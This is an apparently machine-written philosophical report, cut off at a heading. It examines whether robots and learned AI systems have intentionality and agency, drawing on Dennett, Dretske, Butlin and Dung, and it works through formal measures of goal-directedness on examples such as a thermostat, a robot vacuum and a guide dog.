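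Any account like this makes content depend on history. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a living person. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains that the copy has no ancestors and no past in which it learned anything, so these theories have the odd consequence that its states are not about anything, however sensibly it talks. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that, likewise, an untrained AI model whose random settings happened to match those of a trained one would represent nothing, though even brief further training would begin to change that. Real robots do not raise this problem, because copies of a trained model share its history. When a company copies the model into a thousand humanoids, each copy has its settings because they worked in training.

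### Dennett on belief as predictability

Daniel Dennett argued that one can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as rational. The last method, which he called the intentional stance, involves working out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants. On his view, any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them.

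Not everything qualifies. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds nothing, because anyone could already predict that it would stay put. The stance is more useful with a driverless car. A pedestrian who thinks "it has seen me and wants to avoid hitting me" can predict that the car will slow down, and could never work that out from the wiring in time. The stance can also go wrong. The student who thought that the BagSight backpack wanted to go to the fireworks would have made bad predictions as soon as the sound and the light came from different places.

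If Dennett is right, the distinction between original and derived intentionality does not hold. He imagines a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect their frozen body until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and change its plans for hundreds of years with nobody to help it. If its goals are merely derived because its builder gave it a purpose, then human goals are derived too, because natural selection shaped human bodies in ways that preserve genes. So if people's inner states can be about things despite this origin, the robot's can be too. Bryson's remark that robots get all their goals from us may therefore be true without setting robots apart from people.

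The usual objection to the intentional stance is that it attributes beliefs even to thermostats. The AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thinks this implication is ruinous for any theory that has it, because a theory of mind should distinguish minds from thermostats and livers. He says the difference must lie in the systems themselves, or anyone could decide to treat hurricanes as having minds and people as lacking them. Harnad agrees that behaviour we can interpret as purposeful need not be purposeful. Dennett was willing to count the thermostat as a limiting case with very few, very simple beliefs, and replied that the patterns the stance picks out in behaviour are real. Someone who refused to use the stance on a driverless car would miss something true about how it behaves.

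A humanoid under remote control is a harder case for Dennett. If a hidden operator moves its arms, an observer can predict its behaviour very well by crediting it with beliefs about towels, but the beliefs belong to the operator. Dennett could say that the believer is the robot and operator together. But an observer would have to know where the control comes from to know that this is the right system, and the robot's behaviour alone doesn't reveal that.

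### Robots trained on text, images and actions

The accounts differ on whether the systems in the five test cases have states that are about anything in their own right.

| Case | Searle | Learned function (Dretske) | Intentional stance (Dennett) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No, derived only | Barely |
| Robot vacuum | No | Only if training shaped the states | Yes, a few simple ones |
| Driverless car | No | Yes, where training shaped the states | Yes |
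| Guide dog | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humanoid with a learned model | No | Yes, where training shaped the states | Yes |

The vacuum's map is a tricky case for Dretske. Its intentionality is derived if engineers settled what each mark stands for, just as a thermometer's makers settled what the height of the column stands for. The map might seem to belong to the robot because no engineer decided that it would show a sofa under the window, but nobody decided what the thermometer would read this morning either.

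Learned models are different because nobody assigns meanings to their inner states. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give these states content, even in a language model that has processed only text. Human writing carries information about the world, so the model has an indirect causal link to it. Developers then train the model further on people's judgements of its answers. If the judges prefer accurate answers, training strengthens the inner states that track the facts, and tracking the facts becomes their function.

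More tentatively, they argue that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves from written records of Othello games. Researchers found inner states in the model that matched the positions of the pieces. When the researchers altered those states to switch a piece to the other side, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

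Whether a robot's body affects what its states are about therefore depends on how the model and the body were combined. In Google's SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller carries them out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. Likewise, if the researchers left GPT Astra unchanged when they connected it to the humanoid that fetched the medicine, its states represent nothing about medicine that they didn't represent before.

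Other robots use a single network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. RT-2 and OpenVLA are examples, and Coelho Mollo and Millière add Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series in a 2026 blog post with the same title as their paper. They argue that training keeps some of these models' inner states because those states help the robot change the world in a particular way.

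That account is plausible, but it fits RT-2 and OpenVLA less well than it fits a robot that learns from its own attempts and does worse in training whenever it drops the towel. RT-2 and OpenVLA learned largely by imitating recorded demonstrations, so training directly rewarded a match with the recorded movement. The state of the towel affected training only because people had recorded successful folds.

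### Whether grounding needs a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. They cite SayCan as evidence that it isn't sufficient. To show that it isn't necessary, they compare language models with people who have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it because they have learned about it from others. The comparison is limited, as the blog post acknowledges, because people rely on others for only some of their knowledge, whereas a text-only model relies on them for all of it. On Harnad's account, "zebra" can inherit its meaning from "horse" and "stripes", but only because the robot has dealt with horses and stripes itself.

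The argument about human judges also has a gap, because judges reward answers they believe are accurate. Training may therefore favour states that track what judges will accept, even where the judges are wrong. Whether a towel has fallen on the floor doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so a body may give training a better test of success, without being the only way to get one.

Philosophers remain divided about referential grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that it is the right notion but maintains that the problem remains unsolved for language models. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. For a robot, the benefit would be fairly modest but important, since a state that is about a particular medicine can guide a search for it whether or not the robot understands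 what medicine is.

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, raises a more basic difficulty. Engineers also tune an ordinary feedback controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a steady heat, until it guides behaviour successfully. People decide what counts as success in both cases, so he asks why only the neural network should have contents of its own. One possible answer is that the contents can belong to the system even when people set the standard of success. A trainer decides when the guide dog gets its reward, but the dog's state is still about kerbs. This answer doesn't exclude the oven controller, though, if tuning it creates states that carry information and persist because they do. Anyone who accepts the account should probably accept that the controller has a few very simple contents too. Others think a training history isn't enough and also require that the system's continued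 existence depend on its own activity.

If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, intentionality does not support premise 4, that it is the body that makes robots more than mere instruments. A language model on a server could have states about towels, and a robot with a camera and two arms could lack them.

### Whether intentionality comes in halves

Searle denies that a computer's states are partly about things, as one might suppose a robot's are. He accepts that understanding can be partial, since he understands English well, French less well, German worse still and Chinese not at all. But he says that the computer's understanding is "zero", not partial like his German.

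Someone who doesn't share his view of computers can still doubt that there are half-contents. A rough sketch map of Paris is wholly about Paris, even though it leaves out most of the streets. Similarly, if a robot vacuum represents only walls, furniture and dust, it represents fewer and simpler things than a dog does, but it represents them just as much. A robot's contents may also differ from ours. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that AI systems could have partly or fully "alien" contents, because their training is so unlike human learning. A humanoid's inner state might track a graspable feature that towels, curtains and plastic bags share but that people have no word for. This content would be strange to us, but the state would still be wholly about that feature.

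There can still be borderline cases. If training gives a state its function, there is probably no exact moment when the state acquires it, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. A single system can also combine both sorts of intentionality. When an owner types "kitchen" onto a robot's map, the label is about the kitchen because of the owner, even if the robot's states that track the walls came from its own learning.

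The humanoid that fetched the medicine is harder to describe, because it divided the work between a language model, stored images and ready-made skills. Perhaps only the robot as a whole represented that the medicine was in the drawer. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open which part of such a system has the contents, or whether they belong to the whole system over time.

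## Standards of agency, and where robots meet them

Having states that are about something is not enough to make a thing an agent. A map is about a city, but it doesn't do anything. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed. Many start from human intentional action, which makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency, as Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency*. It is easier to start with permissive standards and work up to strict ones, noting which of the five test cases each standard excludes. This also tests the first two premises of the argument for a category between instruments and agents: that robots have goals of their own, and so are not mere instruments, and that they are still not full agents.

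### Agents at a chosen level of detail

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) set a very permissive standard for agency that does not require a mind. They treat an agent as a system that moves between states and is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing state, autonomous if it can change state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which it changes state.

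Each criterion applies only at a "level of abstraction", meaning a choice of which features to observe. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), Floridi and Sanders give the example of a rock. Someone who watches it for ten seconds from ten metres away doesn't see it respond to anything, but a more patient observer could call it interactive because it absorbs heat by day and gives it off at night. Similarly, software that learns looks adaptable to a customer who only sees it improve. A programmer who can read the code sees it follow the same rules throughout, so at that level it isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent.

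An ordinary thermostat is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable. Whether a robot vacuum meets all three criteria depends on who describes it. Its owner sees it start cleaning unprompted, steer round a chair and do better after a few runs, which meets all three. Its engineers see a fixed program for updating a map, which suggests that it doesn't adapt. But a neuroscientist who knew how connections in a guide dog's brain change could also describe the dog's training as a process that follows fixed rules. If explaining how something learns were enough to show that it doesn't adapt, nothing would adapt. It seems better to say that the vacuum changes its rules for steering by following other rules for learning.

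Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, objects that an octopus's arm also meets the criteria. About three fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its arms, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus fetches food, the arm itself determines where to bend. Yet the agent is the octopus, not its arm. The arm's movement counts as fetching only because the food ends up at the mouth, and a severed arm making the same motion might only be twitching. Figà-Talamanca concludes that the arm lacks "functional unity", which involves both generating goals and pursuing them, and that AI systems lack it too. For example, a self-driving car's software is driving somewhere only because a passenger wants to go there.

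The octopus is a good counterexample to the criteria, but the argument is weaker when it moves from octopus arms to cars. A handler's destination also explains why a guide dog turns left, and the dog is still an agent. Figà-Talamanca allows that a sailor's steering makes sense even to someone who doesn't know the whole voyage, whereas a compass needle's movements don't make sense without its user. A car's swerve around a cyclist seems more like the sailor's steering, since a bystander can see what it is for. That leaves only the claim that the car did not generate its own goals.

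### List and Pettit's functional conditions

Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed three conditions for agency in *Group Agency* (2011), partly to show that companies and committees could be agents. An agent has representational states, which depict how things are in its environment, and motivational states, which specify how things should be. It can also process the two together to intervene when the environment doesn't match the specification. One of their examples is a small wheeled robot that looks for fallen cylinders on a table and sets them upright. The conditions are functional, so an agent can be made of any material that lets it perform these functions.

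A robot vacuum that maps the floor and looks for dust meets the conditions for agency. A thermostat very nearly meets them too, with a metal strip for the actual temperature, a dial for the desired one, and a switch connecting them. Requiring original intentionality would exclude the thermostat, but it would also exclude the vacuum if engineers settled what every mark on its map means. Without that requirement, the conditions make premise 1 true of almost any robot, because a motivational state is a simple kind of goal. They make premise 2 true only if a "full" agent has to be something more than an agent.

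### Learning what a step is good for

Patrick Butlin has a principled reason for not counting the thermostat as an agent. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) starts from the idea that an agent's activity, unlike a glacier's, can succeed or fail. A heart's activity can too, because hearts have a function, but a heart isn't an agent. So Butlin needs to explain what having a goal involves beyond having a function.

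Dretske thought that an agent's behaviour must come from learning, through internal states that have acquired the function of indicating something. Butlin thinks this standard is too weak, because AlexNet, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets it. In training, AlexNet produced a label for each picture, received the correct one and adjusted its settings. Some pattern inside it came to cause the label "panda" because that pattern coincided with pictures of pandas, which is all that Dretske's conditions require. But AlexNet doesn't pursue anything, since its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

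In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs do affect what it meets next. At each step it receives an observation, produces an action and gets a reward, which is just a number. Nobody tells it which action would have been correct. It has to find out which actions lead to the most reward in total, including actions that earn nothing in themselves. One common method, Q-learning, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate by an amount that depends on this error:

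R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot gets 10 points for grasping a medicine bottle and none for opening the drawer it is in. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the robot corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it opens the drawer, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so nothing changes. It then grasps the bottle, which ends the task. The error is 10, and the estimate for grasping rises to 5. The next time it opens the drawer, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for opening rises to 2.25. Opening the drawer earns no points itself, so its estimate rises only because it leads to grasping the bottle.

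On what Butlin calls the instrumental view, an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions.

1. At least some of the time, it responds to different inputs with different outputs, and it does so because of a process that involves learning.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs change later inputs influences it, and its function is to promote a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction.

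The guide dog passes easily, while the thermostat fails because it doesn't learn. A robot programmed to run efficiently through one maze also fails, because it takes useful steps but hasn't learned them. So does a vacuum that follows factory rules for bumping and turning. A vacuum that explores a room, builds a map and works out routes on it is a borderline case, because it has learned for itself which movements lead where, although engineers wrote the route-finding program.

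By Butlin's standard, whether a learned robot is an agent depends partly on how it was trained. A system that learned by trial and error is still an agent after it stops learning, because its outputs still result from the right process. But if engineers recorded everything that system did and trained a second one to copy it, in the way AlexNet was trained, Butlin denies that the copy would be an agent, even if it behaved identically. RT-2 and OpenVLA, which learned largely from recorded demonstrations, look more like the copy. A humanoid that learned to fold towels only by imitation would therefore not be an agent, while one that learned the same folds by trial and error would be.

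This verdict is hard to accept if agency is something a robot has now, because the two robots' behaviour in the living room would be indistinguishable. Butlin can reply that the explanations differ. One robot smooths the towel because its own smoothing led to good folds, and the other because somebody else's did. This difference is real, but it matters more for explaining where the behaviour came from than for living with the robot.

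Butlin also concluded in 2022 that large language models were not agents in their basic form, because they had learned to predict the next word in texts that their predictions could not change. That reasoning no longer applies to the leading models, which developers have since trained by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, such as repairing software, where each command changes the model's next input. A model trained this way meets both conditions, so a humanoid robot that it controls contains at least one agent.

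### Acting for reasons

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that some of these systems may even act for reasons. The Q-learning robot only looks up which action scores best, but other systems learn a model of what each action leads to, use it to search through possible sequences of actions, and choose the one with the best predicted results. They represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act because of those facts. The forum post *Feedback is central to agency* describes driverless cars as working roughly this way, by observing the other vehicles and then searching for a plan. If a car slows because its model predicts that a cyclist will swerve, the prediction looks rather like its reason for slowing.

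Psychologists test for the difference in animals. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets, and the experimenters then make the pellets unappealing by pairing them with illness, away from the lever. If the rat then presses less, before it has tasted another pellet from the lever, it is taking the pellets' new value into account. If it presses as often as before, it is acting from habit. One could try a similar test on a humanoid by telling it that the medicine has expired and seeing whether it still goes to the drawer.

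Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, objects that calculating outcomes is not the same as having reasons. When a person reaches for a cup, their brain calculates how far to extend the arm, but these calculations are not the person's reasons for anything. Stephen Butterfill's *Two kinds of purposive action* suggests an intermediate description. It distinguishes actions done for reasons from actions that draw on information without reflection and occur because they are in fact reasonable. A car braking for a cyclist could well be an action of the second kind.

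Donald Davidson's account of action is the standard one in philosophy. According to Longin's summary in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an action is something done intentionally and for reasons, and the right beliefs and desires must cause it in the right way. The last condition excludes accidents. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and believes that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves the climber so much that the climber's grip loosens. The belief and desire caused this, but the climber didn't let go intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what "the right way" is.

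Longin thinks this standard excludes every existing AI system, because a system's beliefs and desires would have to arise within it, whereas programmers supply whatever meaning a computer's states have. This is Searle's argument again, and it is weaker for networks whose states acquired their functions through training. On Davidson's view, the standard also excludes animals that lack language. He held that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, which in turn requires language, so a guide dog has no beliefs and does not act.

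Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), identified intentional actions by whether the question "Why?" applies to them, rather than by their cause. The question must ask for a reason for acting, and it doesn't apply if the person answers "I wasn't aware I was doing that". In her best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, pumps to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. Each answer to "Why?" gives a wider description of the same action. Anscombe added that the man knows what he is doing without having to watch himself do it. She also allowed that animals without language can have intentions, since she thought we describe a cat stalking a bird in the same terms.

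A humanoid run by a language model can answer "Why are you opening the drawer?" with "To get the medicine". If the model chose the drawer-opening skill as a step towards getting the medicine, the answer is probably right. If one network moves the arms and a separate one does the talking, the answer may be a plausible guess about movements the other network controls. Even if the model did choose the skill, it may have to check the camera to find out whether the drawer is opening. Anscombe would say that it then knows about the movement as an observer does.

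### Five dimensions and five profiles

Dung measures five things separately instead of picking one of these standards. The fifth is the capacity to act for reasons, which Dung calls "intentionality", though this report has so far used that word to mean aboutness.

| Dimension | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks certain states in many situations and restores them after a disturbance | Represents how good outcomes are and what leads to them, then picks the best action |
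| Autonomy | Starts its own activity | Also learns enough to acquire goals its designer did not intend |
| Efficacy | Acts while a human supervises, corrects or helps, or acts only in a virtual world | Succeeds in the physical world with no human help or monitoring |
| Planning | Has learned that a step can be worth taking for what it makes possible | Makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Has beliefs that it can combine and revise | Can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them |

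Goal-directedness comes first because Dung thinks a system needs at least a little of it to score on any of the other dimensions. A robot that moved entirely at random might need no help, but it would not be an agent. At the lower level, a system has a goal as long as attributing that goal to it helps to predict or explain what it does, as on Dennett's intentional stance. A chess program has a goal in this sense, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out.

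Applied to the five test cases, the levels give roughly these profiles.

| Case | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Low at most: restores one temperature | Low: switches the heating unprompted | High: needs no help | None | None |
| Robot vacuum | Low: seeks out dust | Low: can start by itself | Fairly high: works unwatched until it gets stuck | Low if it learns its own map | None |
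| Driverless car | High if it compares predicted outcomes | Low: developers fix its aims | Middling: staff help about 4 times per 100 rides | Low or higher, if learned | None shown |
| Guide dog | Probably high | High: picks up preferences nobody trained | High | At least low | Disputed: may have beliefs without reflection |
| Humanoid with a learned model | Low, or high if the model weighs outcomes | Low: finishes a task alone but waits for instructions | Low: fails often, with people ready to step in | Fairly high: can search for an object in several steps | Disputed: can state reasons, which may not guide its movements |

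The thermostat scores high for efficacy because Dung measures efficacy by how little help a system needs to reach its goals, not by how much it can do, and a thermostat needs no help. The dog's high score for autonomy rests on Dung's remark that cats and other mammals behave flexibly and gain new preferences during their lives. A guide dog, for example, can develop an interest in bread that no designer intended.

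Some of the humanoid's entries would have been lower if they had followed Dung's own description of language models. Dung gives them no autonomy, because ChatGPT starts only when somebody prompts it, and no efficacy, because it produces only text. Dung was describing models without other equipment, but by late 2026 developers routinely supply that equipment. Software agents built on language models work through long tasks, give commands to other programs and check the results without a new prompt at each step. In the kitchen experiment, the output of GPT Astra moved a robot's hands. Dung also took a chatbot's inability to carry knowledge between conversations as a sign that it could not plan far ahead, but the kitchen robot kept images from its first tour and later used them to find the medicine.

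### The case against even basic agency

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, would replace most of the machines' entries with "none". Their model of a basic agent is a bacterium, which swims towards nutrients and away from harmful substances and keeps adjusting itself to stay alive. They borrow Floridi and Sanders' criteria, but also require an agent to pursue aims of its own. They argue that current AI falls short because its objectives are fixed in advance by its designers, and because it doesn't really adapt, since it depends on static training data and cannot learn from what happens to it in use.

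The premise about adaptation is partly right, since many robots leave the factory with a trained network whose settings no longer change. But a robot can change what it does without changing those settings, as the kitchen robot did by storing images. A vacuum that learns the layout of a new flat also adapts in an ordinary sense.

Bacteria are not obviously better than robots at adapting. *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims in straight runs and occasionally tumbles to face a new direction. It compares the current concentration of food with the concentration a few seconds ago, and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. Its sensors also adjust to the background level. But the bacterium inherited this mechanism and doesn't invent another when it fails. If following a fixed rule for adjusting one's behaviour prevents real adaptation, the bacterium doesn't adapt either.

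The bacterium's objective is equally fixed, since it did not choose survival and cannot decide to care about something else. Formosa and colleagues could answer that survival is still the bacterium's *own* goal, because nobody imposed it and the bacterium is the one that lives or dies. This is a much better reason for separating it from a robot vacuum, which goes on existing whether it cleans or not. But this answer relies on self-maintenance, a condition that enactive theorists of mind defend on other grounds, rather than on either of the two premises.

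The permissive standards also can't all be ranked by strictness, because neither Butlin's standard nor the one Formosa and colleagues set is stricter than the other. The bacterium passes Formosa and colleagues' test but seems to fail Butlin's, because it hasn't learned which steps lead to food. A robot that learned by trial and error to open drawers passes Butlin's test but fails theirs.

### Longin's gradual scale

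Longin thinks it is a mistake to choose between standards of agency. No AI system is an agent under Davidson's narrow notion, but all of them are under a broad one, which Longin takes from the enactive theorists' conditions for minimal agency. Those theorists doubt that their conditions apply to machines. Under either notion, a humanoid and a program that makes medical diagnoses are classified the same way, despite the apparent difference between them. Longin therefore proposes a scale, with the broad notion at the bottom, the narrow one at the top and further sets of criteria in between.

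One possible standard between instrument and agent is a "minimal theory of mind", which Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly developed to explain how young children and apes keep track of what others believe without fully understanding beliefs. The system has to link others' movements to goals and notice objects within its field of awareness. It also has to register where an object was and expect action to be based on that location, even after the object has moved. The kitchen robot did something like this last step when it registered a location and went to the drawer in its stored images. Longin thought in 2020 that common AI systems would qualify only if somebody designed them to attribute goals to what they observe.

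Longin is right that a single yes-or-no standard hides differences worth describing. But keeping track of other minds is an odd measure of how much of an agent something is, since a solitary animal that hunts with great skill might do badly on it. The scale also starts at the broad notion of an agent rather than at instruments, so a system in the middle lies between two kinds of agent.

Maud van Lier's work on laboratory AI supports not treating "instrument" as a point on the same scale as "agent". In *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency* (2023), she argues that "agent" is a better word than "instrument" for systems that observe and intervene in an experiment by themselves. But she adds that a system can play this active part even when its overall role in the research is instrumental. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*,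 she calls for AI research to use "agent" more narrowly, for something that things can be "up to". It may be up to a robot which way it goes around a sofa, but not whether it cleans at all.

### What happens to "between"

In Dung's account, as with Chai and Railton's seven scales, one system ranks above another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The guide dog therefore ranks above the robot vacuum, assuming it plans at least as well. Neither the driverless car nor the humanoid ranks above the other, because the car needs less help and the humanoid probably plans more flexibly. The humanoid also doesn't rank above the thermostat, because the thermostat never needs anyone to step in. Someone could avoid the thermostat result by redefining efficacy as how much a system can change, but that probably still wouldn't rank the car and the humanoid against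 each other.

Robots certainly lie between instruments and agents in a weak sense. A hammer scores zero on every dimension of agency, an imaginary perfect agent scores the maximum, and every other profile falls somewhere between them. But that is also true of dogs and toddlers, and not all people score the maximum either. Dung points out that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, lack efficacy but score high on every other dimension. A robot vacuum scores higher than they do on efficacy, but nobody would conclude that they are closer to being instruments.

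For robots to form a category in the middle, their profiles would also have to resemble each other and differ from those of other things, and in the table they don't. The vacuum resembles the thermostat more than it resembles the humanoid, and the humanoid has some of its highest scores on the standards where the vacuum has its lowest.

Denying that agency has several dimensions is one way to restore a single order. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency by one essential property, the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. On that view, a driverless car that predicts the results of alternative manoeuvres is an agent, and a vacuum that only follows rules for bumping and turning is not. But then some robots are agents and the rest are not, and none stands between instruments and agents.

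## Mathematical tests that separate agents from devices

People who agree on a standard of agency can still disagree about whether a particular robot meets it, because they differ over what counts as having a goal or adapting. Some researchers have tried to settle this by measurement. Most of their tests start from Dennett's idea that a system has goals if treating it as having them helps predict what it does.

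### Predicting behaviour from a goal or a rule

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same system. One can describe it as a device, by stating directly which output follows each input, or as an agent, by stating its goal and working out which actions would achieve it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because someone who says it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it falls in a parabola. The network that picked moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because its input-output rule is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. For a thermostat, "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

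Each type of description covers many hypotheses, such as different possible goals. Every hypothesis gives some probability to the actions that the system actually took. Let G be the average of these probabilities over the goal hypotheses, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and let D be the same average over the device hypotheses. If agents and devices were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives:

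P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a simulated triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each goal hypothesis made one balloon the target and allowed for some mistakes. Under the device hypotheses, the triangle's next move depended only on its previous move and what was directly in front of it. By this calculation, the triangle was almost certainly a device when it ran in circles or turned at each wall, and almost certainly an agent when it went straight to the magenta balloon. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum 36, because that balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule.

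When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the probability was 0.92 for "device" and 0.08 for "agent". Neither type of description predicted the random moves well, but the calculation included only these two, so most of the probability went to the one that predicted them slightly better.

### A robot vacuum makes four moves

In an invented example, a robot vacuum can go in one of two directions at each step, and it goes towards the dustier one four times in a row. If it is an agent seeking dust, each move had a probability of 0.9. If it is a device whose rule ignores dust, each had a probability of 0.5. Then G = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 and D = 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.063, so the behaviour was about ten times as probable under the agent hypothesis.

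Someone who began with a probability of 0.2 that the vacuum was an agent should now believe it with this probability:

(0.2 × 0.656) / (0.2 × 0.656 + 0.8 × 0.063) ≈ 0.72

Someone who began at 0.02 should reach only about 0.18. Both people saw the same four moves and reasoned correctly, but one now thinks the vacuum is probably an agent and the other thinks it probably isn't. More evidence would bring their estimates closer together. After twelve such moves, the first would be above 0.99 and the second at about 0.96.

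The choice of device hypothesis can matter even more than the starting probability. Suppose a sceptic proposes the rule "turn towards whichever side the dust sensor reads higher", which also gives each move a probability of 0.9. Then G equals D, and the starting probability stays the same however many moves are observed.

### Changing what an action leads to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this approach considers only what a system actually does, so it may attribute a goal to something that suits an outcome by chance. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper proposes that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

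In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Suppose experimenters then put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and let the mouse discover this over many trials. Going right now gets the cheese with probability only 0.30, and a mouse that is trying to get the cheese will start going left.

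To turn this into a general procedure, Kenton and colleagues look for causal links between variables. These include the mouse's decision rule and the odds that govern the ice and the cheese. A variable W directly affects a variable V if, for some settings of all the other variables Y, changing W changes how likely the values of V are:

P(V | do(Y = y, W = w)) ≠ P(V | do(Y = y, W = w′))

Here "do" means that the experimenters set the value themselves instead of observing it. Two further checks identify the decision and the goal. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it ended up, its decision rule should stop responding to the odds of the cheese being on the right. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, the rule should stop responding to the ice, which shows that reaching a particular square was only a means of getting cheese.

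A thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They reason similarly about a robot trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts but the finished robot generally doesn't, so they count only the training process as an agent. Butlin's standard, however, counts the finished robot as an agent.

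A guide dog passes because it can learn a new way home when the old one stops working. A humanoid run by a language model might also pass, even if its network no longer changes. If its owner tells it that the left handle now opens the right-hand drawer and it switches handles, it has adapted to a change in what its action does. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also adopts this definition, under the name "functional agency".

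### How much a goal improves prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree instead of a yes or no. They also noticed that one can draw the same causal model with or without separate variables for the underlying rules and odds, and that Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision with n options, the formula is:

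MEG = max over π* of E[log π*(action | situation) − log(1/n)]

Each π* models how a system with that goal would behave at some level of competence, and is otherwise as random as possible. E is the average over the system's actual behavior. The formula uses the π* that best predicts this behavior, and for a series of decisions it adds up the gains.

Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives this a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's MEG is therefore 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location.

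These numbers are not fractions of an agent, since the maximum rises with the number of options and decisions. They also don't measure sophistication. A thermostat that always switches the heating the right way gets 0.69 for each on-or-off decision, the same as the perfect mouse. The three tests therefore treat the thermostat quite differently:

| Test | Result it gives | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
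| Orseau and colleagues | Probability of being an agent | Close to a tie |
| Kenton and colleagues | Agent or not | Not an agent without its designers |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Gain in prediction | Maximum for each decision |

MEG also depends on how hard the goal is. In a simulated grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to four, and the score of an optimally behaving system fell from 37.8 to 18.9. Success is weaker evidence that a system was aiming at the goal when more ways of behaving would succeed.

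The score also depends on the choice of variables. Any completely predictable system scores the maximum if its "goal" is defined as performing the actions it performs, while a system may score low because nobody measured what it was pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that MEG measures the evidence of goals that the chosen variables provide, and warn that a low score does not prove a lack of goals.

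A later measure separates having a goal from being good at reaching it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), a score of 1 means a system makes full use of its abilities on a task, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks may build a poor tower and still score 1. A similar measure would be useful for humanoids, because a robot that drops a towel may have a clumsy hand rather than a weak goal.

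### Whether 0.5 means half an agent

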